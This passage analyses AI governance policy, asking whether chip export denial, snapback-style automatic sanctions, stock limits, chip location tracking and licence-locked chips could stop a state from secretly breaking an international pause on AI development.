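A follower learns from the leader more slowly as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy. It then has to rely on its own research, so catching up takes longer than the size of the lead suggests. If learning from the leader initially contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research, a six-month lead takes 12 months to close.

The full model adds growth in computing power, which doubles every six months in both countries, even during the pause. Computing power therefore quadruples each year, which only doubles the speed of research. Because research speeds up, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

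The leader stays ahead only if:

detection delay + implementation delay < catch-up time

If the pause is due to end sooner, the leader restarts then anyway. Detection within ten months would be quick enough if the follower cheated at the start of the pause, but if it cheated after a year, it would already be ahead by the time it was detected.

In Gan's model, the leader responds by restarting its own development, with an implementation delay of zero in the main example and one or two months in further tests. Gan doesn't apply the model to export denial, but replacing the implementation delay with the time denial takes to have an effect gives a rough test of whether denial would be fast enough. The table assumes that detection takes one month and shows how many months would be left before the follower catches up.

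| When the follower cheats | Catch-up time | 2-month lag | 7-month lag | 9-month lag | 12-month lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the pause | 12.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | None |
| After 1 year | 8.6 | 5.6 | 0.6 | None | None |
| After 2 years | 5.7 | 2.7 | None | None | None |

If export denial takes more than 12 months to have an effect, it would come too late to stop the training run at any point in the pause, even if the violation were detected instantly. Chinese AI developers reported a shortage nine months after the October 2023 rule, and a lag of that length would be short enough only early in the pause.

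Gan's agreement game sets a stricter test because it assumes that each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from cooperating. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, which in the main example costs too much once the window falls below 6.9 months. The implementation delay therefore can't exceed about 5.1 months at the start of the pause, or 1.7 months after a year. In the first table, only the lags for Russia's carmakers and weapons industry, at under two months, are clearly short enough at the start, and no lag is clearly short enough after a year.

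Even these tests overstate how well export denial would work. A leader that restarts its research moves ahead again, but one that only stops selling chips makes no progress while the follower keeps training on the chips it has. If denial had no lag and froze the follower's computing power on the day it cheated, Gan's equation and published parameters imply that the catch-up time would rise from 12 months to about 15 if the follower cheated at the start of the pause, from 8.6 to 10.4 if it cheated after one year, and from 5.7 to 6.6 after two. The added delay shrinks because a follower that cheats later already has more chips and needs fewer new ones.

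Export denial has so little effect in the model partly because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. Halving the rate of learning adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, about twice as much as either hardware restriction that Gan tests. But the 81% comes from fitting the model to an assumed lead and catch-up time, not from measurement. If the follower depends more on its own research, chips matter more, but it also catches up sooner. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but learns nothing from it needs only 4.4 months to catch up.

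### Programmes that outlast the lag

The violator may need to train several models, each larger than the last, and may want more chips for each one. In the invented example below, a state plans four six-month runs and doubles both its chips and the size of the run each time. The first run uses about 6 × 10^26 FLOP and the fourth about 5 × 10^27.

Other states detect the violation after one month and ban exports immediately. Stocks and smuggling keep new chips coming for another 11 months, so the violating state can still equip its second run. After that, its supply stops completely.

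| Run | Chips planned | Planned end | Chips after the ban | Actual end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100,000 | Month 6 | 100,000 | Month 6 |
| 2 | 200,000 | Month 12 | 200,000 | Month 12 |
| 3 | 400,000 | Month 18 | 200,000 | Month 24 |
| 4 | 800,000 | Month 24 | 200,000 | Month 48 |

The ban doesn't affect the first two runs, but it doubles the length of the programme from two years to four. The state installs its last batch of chips in month 18 of the original 24-month programme, so the ban must stop deliveries before then. If it took 17 months or more to do so, it would have no effect.

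Better algorithms would shorten the delay. If they cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year, the fourth run, starting six months late, would need about 40% less and would end around month 38 instead of month 48. Denial would still delay the programme by more than a year, which could be enough time for other responses.

A violator also needs chips to use its finished model. In Gan's model, a developer working at full speed gives half of its computing power to making models more capable and 5% to safety research, which leaves 45% for customers. A state could move that 45% into training for a few months, but its companies and government would lose much of their AI service. Once the model was ready, the fixed stock of chips would limit how many copies could run at once. This would constrain a state that wanted the model to run much of its economy far more than one that needed a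 few copies for weapons research.

Export denial can also matter if a state needs more computing power each year to keep up with its rivals. Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls now, along with measures against distillation and faster adoption of AI, could give democracies a commanding lead over China by 2028. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in such controls. Still, it is plausible that the controls would take about two years to have an effect, since installing chips and developing a model with them takes 12 to 30 months. If an AI agreement stopped its other members from advancing, a violator would no longer be under pressure to keep up with them.

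The longest projected programme in the literature comes from Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the US and China to jointly control the supply of new chips and audit existing ones. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

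A 1.5% share of the world total at the end of 2025 would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in just over three months. So the same hidden project could break a limit on training within months, yet need more than ten years to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage. Export denial would be far too slow to stop the project from breaking the limit, but it could affect the longer effort to build that AI.

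The estimate of more than a decade is uncertain, and *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially unsure. A decade could also be long enough for export denial to lose its effect. Huawei's revenue recovered in about six years, and the International Center for Law & Economics thinks China could probably supply its own chips within ten years. The other parties would therefore have to stop the violator from building its own chip industry as well as from buying chips.

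*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years, and about a 20% risk that a covert project would overtake the deal or be on track to do so. If these judgements are roughly right, a government openly abandoning the agreement is a greater danger than a covert project. Export denial does least against open abandonment, because the government would still have all its declared chips.

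### Could late damage still deter a violation?

A penalty that comes after the training run can't stop it, but the threat of one might still deter a government from starting. The delay alone doesn't weaken this threat much. If a government discounts future losses by 5% a year, a loss two years away counts for 91% as much as the same loss today. For a leader who discounts by 30% a year, perhaps out of fear of losing power, it counts for 59%.

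Damage from sanctions can keep growing for years, as it has in Russia. *Western Sanctions Cause Significant Losses for Russia's Economy* (2026), by Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, reports that Russian institutions internally estimated the extra cost of buying sanctioned Western goods at $130 billion between 2022 and 2025. KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026) found the economy still stagnant in the first half of 2026 and its vulnerabilities growing. Both sources, an intelligence service in Latvia and an institute in Ukraine, have reasons to emphasise the damage.

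Washington publicly threatened sanctions for weeks, but Russia still invaded Ukraine. Russia's leaders may have expected a short war, doubted the threat or valued victory more than the trade they would lose. It is also hard to judge from one failure how often such threats succeed, because a government that drops a plan after a threat rarely admits it had the plan.

A violator may also expect to adapt. Huawei's revenue fell by 28.6% in 2021, but its net profit rose by 75.9%, according to Fierce Network's *Huawei revenue drops, profits jump in 2021*. The sale of Honor presumably helped, so the increase is weak evidence that the underlying business was healthy. But a government looking for reasons to think it could survive a cutoff would still see the increase as one.

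Gan's game does not include punishment after a successful breakout. In its illustrative payoffs, a country gets 2.5 if both sides comply and 3.2 if it breaks out and nobody responds in time. A later penalty would have to reduce the breakout payoff by more than 0.7 to make compliance the better choice even without monitoring.

The penalty must be much larger if the violator thinks its new model will help it escape. If the chance of escape is *q*, the expected cost exceeds 0.7 only when:

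penalty > 0.7 / (1 − q)

With a 50% chance of escape, the penalty has to exceed 1.4. With a 90% chance, it has to exceed 7, more than twice the value of the breakout. If the violator is certain it will escape, no penalty is large enough.

Deterrence therefore fails mainly when a government expects the finished model to free it from the effects of sanctions. It might believe the model would give it military superiority, so that other states couldn't keep their sanctions in place, or make its economy productive enough to do without their trade. Finke similarly argues that reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it. It is uncertain whether they would.

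The threat of export denial may also fail to deter a government that expects other states to lift their controls in exchange for rare earths or some other concession, as Washington did with Nvidia's H20 chip. It may also fail if the government thinks those states would impose the same controls even if it complied, because it would then have little to lose by cheating.

A single successful run might not be decisive. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader after 12 months. But if the leader restarts on schedule, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed. A follower that expected this outcome would have good reason to fear years of lost trade, but one that wrongly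 expected to win with its first model would still go ahead.

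## What could make export denial take effect sooner?

Governments could probably shorten the lag by about a year if they agreed in advance on complete rules that took effect everywhere on the same day. This would help against a violator that still needs new chips or parts. To stop a violator that is training on chips it already owns, governments would need a way to switch those chips off, which was still a proposal in late 2026.

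The time savings below are rough estimates based on the earlier cases. They can't simply be added together, because a target draws on its stocks while also buying from allies that are slower to impose controls.

| Part of the lag | Past delay | Remedy | Months saved | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete first rule | 12 months for Huawei | Complete rules that start automatically | Up to 12 | Less room to negotiate |
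| Slower allies | About 6 months for chipmaking tools | Adoption on the same day | 5–6 | Lost sales |
| Grace periods | 1–4 months | Immediate enforcement | 1–4, or about 9 with stockpiling | Broken contracts |
| Stocks of parts | Up to 12 months for memory | Limits on reserves | Up to 10 | Less protection against ordinary shortages |
| Installed chips | 7–20 months to lose 5% of computing power | Licences that expire | 7–20 | Security risks and foreign control |

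### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The best real example of an automatic penalty is the return of United Nations sanctions on Iran in September 2025. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from the sanctions. As an expert explained to Just Security, an online law journal, the countries that negotiated the deal worried that if Iran broke it, one of the Security Council's five permanent members would veto new sanctions. So they included a procedure called snapback, which no veto could block.

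Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), a briefing from an independent organisation that follows the Council, describes the steps for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. A country that suspects a serious violation first complains to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to settle the dispute. If that fails, the country notifies the Security Council, which then has 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. Otherwise the old sanctions return, so a permanent member can bring them back by vetoing the resolution.

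| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 28 August | Britain, France and Germany notify the Council |
| 8 September | South Korea, as Council president, presents a draft to continue the relief |
| 19 September | The draft fails, with four votes for and nine against |
| 26 September | The Council rejects a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month extension |
| 28 September | The sanctions return |

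*Security Council LIVE* (UN News, 2025) reports the Council vote of 26 September. The sanctions returned on schedule, and the European Union and Britain reimposed their own straight afterwards, according to IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*.

Deciding to start the 30-day process took far longer than the process itself. The three European countries opened the dispute stage in January 2020, then suspended it, and notified the Council 67 months after first opening it. By then their right to use snapback had seven weeks left. They also wanted to finish before Russia took over the Council presidency in October. An AI agreement with the same procedure could still lose years if its members hesitated to use it.

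Members could tie the penalty to an event instead, such as the expulsion of inspectors or a measured training run above the limit. This would remove most of the delay, but a faulty measurement could set off sanctions against an innocent state. It would also leave less time to bargain. The Europeans kept negotiating with Iran during the 30 days and had offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran restored inspectors' access.

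Even if no one hesitated, the timetable in the Iran nuclear deal would be too slow for some AI violations. Its two stages take up to a total of 65 days, a week longer than a 58-day training run by a leading state.

### What the sanctions on Iran changed in practice

China and Russia never accepted that the sanctions had returned. Iran argued that the Europeans had lost their rights under the deal by breaking their own commitments, and Russia added that the Europeans had not completed the dispute stage. Britain maintained that the process was valid and that six resolutions were back in force, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia replied that the resolution behind the deal had expired on 18 October 2025, according to another transcript.

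The United States tried to start the procedure in August 2020, but most other Council members dismissed the attempt because the US had left the deal two years before. An AI agreement would need to specify whether a state that has withdrawn, or broken a minor rule, can still trigger a penalty.

The disagreement disabled the UN's enforcement system. The sanctions committee held no meetings in its first eight months (Security Council Report, *Iran*, 2026). China and Russia apparently blocked an update to its list of sanctioned people and organisations, as well as the appointment of eight experts to monitor violations. The committee still had no chair in September, when Russia's envoy said Moscow would not allow the sanctions to return "under any circumstances" (The National, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). A week later, China and Russia vetoed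 an extension of the experts' mandate (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026).

Trade also continued after the sanctions returned on 28 September 2025. European intelligence sources told CNN that 2,000 tons of sodium perchlorate, an ingredient for missile fuel, began arriving in Iran from China the next day. An expert estimated that this was enough for about 500 missiles. Bell and Mezzofiore write in *Western intelligence says Iran is rearming despite UN sanctions, with China’s help* that the restored UN lists named a chemical made from sodium perchlorate but not sodium perchlorate itself, which gave China room to argue that the sales were legal. Outdated lists would be a bigger problem for AI, since chips change much faster than missile fuel. An agreement would need to update its lists every year or ban whole categories of goods.

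Oil shows a similar pattern. In *Sanctions without shock?*, Kozhanov (2026) expected Iran's oil exports to stay at 1.3 to 1.6 million barrels a day for the next 6 to 12 months, close to the 2025 level, because American sanctions had already pushed the trade into covert channels. Iran's discount to buyers did grow, from $3–6 a barrel to $8–10 in late 2025. Later figures would be a poor test of this forecast, because the United States and Israel began attacking Iran in February 2026.

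The sanctions also made Iran's nuclear programme harder to monitor. Iran responded by moving to suspend a new inspection agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Export denial after an AI violation could also make monitoring harder if the accused state expelled the remaining inspectors.

Snapback therefore allowed sanctions to be restored over a great power's objection but did not ensure that they were enforced. It would save more time in an agreement whose main suppliers all supported the penalty. Huawei is a better guide to the possible gain. The rule that covered its processors came a year after its first listing, so a complete rule on the first day might have saved about 12 months. It would also have given Huawei less time to stockpile.

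### Allies and grace periods

The coalition against Russia showed that governments can act together within days if they have prepared. An AI agreement could require each member to pass an export ban in advance, to take effect once the members declare a violation. For chipmaking tools, this could save the six months or so that Japan and the Netherlands often took to follow American rules.

The MATCH Act would shorten that delay only slightly, because it gives allies 150 days to align their controls. On 3 December 2026, it and two other chip bills got the final approval needed to join the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, negotiators had already softened the MATCH Act by requiring companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted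 tools in China, instead of banning that work outright.

Allies would bear a large part of the cost of adopting export controls immediately. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. Members could agree to compensate companies for lost sales, which might make a government less likely to delay at the last moment.

Ending grace periods would save the one to four months that officials have typically allowed, and sometimes much more. In December 2024, for example, Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks to China. If Huawei received 80% of them and lost a fifth of those in packaging, as Epoch AI assumes for all Huawei's foreign memory, it gained about 4.5 million usable stacks, enough for nine months of production at its 2025 rate. Nine months is an upper estimate of the time immediate enforcement would have saved, because some stacks may have shipped before the announcement.

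Companies would object that they had signed contracts in good faith. Sellers could reduce that problem by adding a clause that cancels all deliveries when the members declare a violation. Buyers would presumably ask for lower prices in return.

### Why threats encourage stockpiling, and how limits could help

A buyer has reason to hold extra stock if:

yearly chance of a cutoff × loss the stock would prevent > yearly cost of holding it

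Suppose a company can hold an extra month's supply of memory for $2 million a year and would lose $20 million if it ran out for a month. The extra stock is worth holding if the chance of a cutoff is above 10% a year. A public promise of automatic denial can raise the chance above 10% for any state that fears an accusation. A state that has already decided to break the agreement is almost certain it will be cut off, so it would buy even more.

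Sellers respond to threats in much the same way. According to some reports, Iran's oil exports briefly passed 1.8 million barrels a day in early 2025 as the country hurried to sell before expected restrictions.

Keeping the planned penalty secret would avoid this rush, but a secret threat can't deter anyone. Limits on stocks would let governments keep the threat public. At Huawei's 2025 rate of use, a limit of two months' supply would have been about 1 million memory stacks, compared with the 13 million that reached China before the 2024 rule took full effect. The first shortage would have come after about two months instead of up to 12.

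Limits on spare chips would matter less, because even a cluster with no spares would lose only about 7% of its chips in ten months if 9% failed each year.

A limit on chips would do more, mainly because the violation would take longer. Cutting a violator's stock from 1 million H100-equivalents to 100,000 would give other states almost nine more months to respond to a run of 10^27 FLOP. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets no such limit on existing chips, and only two of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* would cap chip production.

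Under a low limit, countries would have to give up much of their AI service, and companies with small reserves would suffer more in an ordinary shortage. One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, a generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. That would slow the growth of China's chip stock without China's agreement.

Stock limits also depend on inspection. The Iran deal capped the country's stock of enriched uranium, which can be used to make a bomb. The three European countries said that by August 2025 Iran held more than 8,400 kilograms, over 40 times the limit, and that inspectors couldn't account for several hundred kilograms of the most enriched material. Memory stacks would probably be even harder to find than uranium because they are small and have ordinary commercial uses.

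### Chips that report their location

Location checks would help inspectors find chips that had left their declared site. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a built-in secret key and sends it back. The reply time gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer, unless somebody copies the key. Checks from several servers narrow down where the chip could be.

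Dorsey writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) that developers have demonstrated such checks on Nvidia's H100. Tang and Tran say early versions are accurate only to within a few hundred miles, which could cause mistakes near borders. Nvidia's own software can report which country a chip is in, but in early 2026 this seemed to work only on Blackwell-class chips. According to Faisal, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence.

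The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. A House committee approved a version on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Senators introduced the bill in May 2025, and about 19 months later it is still not law.

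The American chip industry association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing. The technical obstacles are probably smaller than the industry has publicly suggested, at least for new chips.

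Other objections concern security and trade. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that built-in location checks could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing condemned the three bills as a threat to global supply chains.

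Tracking chips could shorten detection time and reduce smuggling, but it wouldn't stop a chip from working. A violator could also disconnect its chips from the tracking servers. The loss of contact would be a warning, but the violator could continue training.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

A licensed chip would stop or slow down unless its owner regularly obtained permission to keep using it. The chip would track how much time or computing it had left. Each licence would be a digitally signed message that added to this allowance, and the chip would check the signature before accepting it. The owner could load the message by hand, so a data centre wouldn't have to be online.

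Ordinary export denial blocks new goods, but owners can keep using the old ones until they fail. If an installed chip needs a new licence every month, its owner depends on regular renewals, much as a phone factory depends on regular deliveries of parts. The issuer also decides how many licences an owner can stockpile.

Suppose a violator starts a 58-day training run and other states stop renewing licences after 30 days. The violator still needs 28 days of training at full speed. If the remaining licences expire at an even rate, they provide the equivalent of half a licence period at full speed.

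| Licence period | Training still possible at full speed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | Stops 58% complete |
| 30 days | 15 days | Stops 78% complete |
| 60 days | 30 days | Finishes about 16 days late |
| 90 days | 45 days | Finishes about 7 days late |

The issuer would have to control the renewal dates, because a violator that renewed every 30-day licence on the day before the decision would have enough time to finish training. A model that is 78% trained could also be useful, or the violator could complete it on unlicensed chips. Weekly licences would be safer but would leave honest users more exposed to a failure in the renewal system.

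The technology for disabling chips is much less mature than location tracking. According to Tang and Tran, Nvidia says its location software can't disable a chip. Three of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include offline licensing and four include kill switches, but these are only proposals, and building a lock that can withstand a government's engineers would take much more work. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips.

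A licence system would also miss most chips already in use, because they have no such lock. If the world's stock of computing power keeps doubling about every nine months, chips without locks would make up an eighth of it 27 months after all new chips began to have them. They would still include most of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025. Governments would have to collect these chips, monitor them closely, or wait years for them to wear out.

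Buyers have good reason to dislike the idea, because a foreign government could shut down their data centres during an unrelated dispute. Anyone who stole the signing key could also keep a violator's chips running. Tang and Tran warn that even lighter monitoring encourages countries to rely on their own technology, which weakens the supplier's leverage. China has reportedly approved some foreign chips only if the buyer also bought Chinese ones in a "70:30" ratio.

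### Violators that make their own chips

A supplier can deny only what it controls, so American licences wouldn't affect the chips China makes itself, which should total about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. A tenth of them could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in a little over five months if they worked together efficiently.

Other countries could still withhold the tools, servicing and memory that Chinese factories need. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that tracking new chips worldwide is feasible because TSMC dominates the packaging of frontier AI chips and only three companies supply their high-bandwidth memory. But this leverage will shrink as CXMT and Huawei improve, and withholding supplies would affect future production much more than chips already in data centres.

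An agreement could instead require Chinese factories to build a lock into their chips that other members also control. Finke describes proposals in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI hardware and can halt development by withholding them, but assumes no such system exists when the agreement starts. China would have to let inspectors check that its chips contained the lock, so the system would depend more on China's consent than on anyone's exports.

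The United States would be even harder to stop, because its Colossus 2 site alone could finish a run of that size in 26 days. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could cut off lithography machines, chips and memory. That would slow the growth of American computing capacity within months, but it would not affect that run. They would also expect retaliation, because their own factories depend on American equipment.

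If Washington issued all the licences, it could disable other countries' chips and keep its own running. Shared keys would remove that advantage, but members would have to decide how many of them must approve a renewal. If every member must, any one of them could shut down another's data centres over a trade dispute. If a majority is enough, a violator with many allies could keep its licences. Snapback let any permanent member of the UN Security Council end Iran's sanctions relief alone, but China and Russia could then ignore the restored sanctions and keep trading. They couldn't keep a chip running by ignoring an expired licence unless they had their own key or could break the lock.
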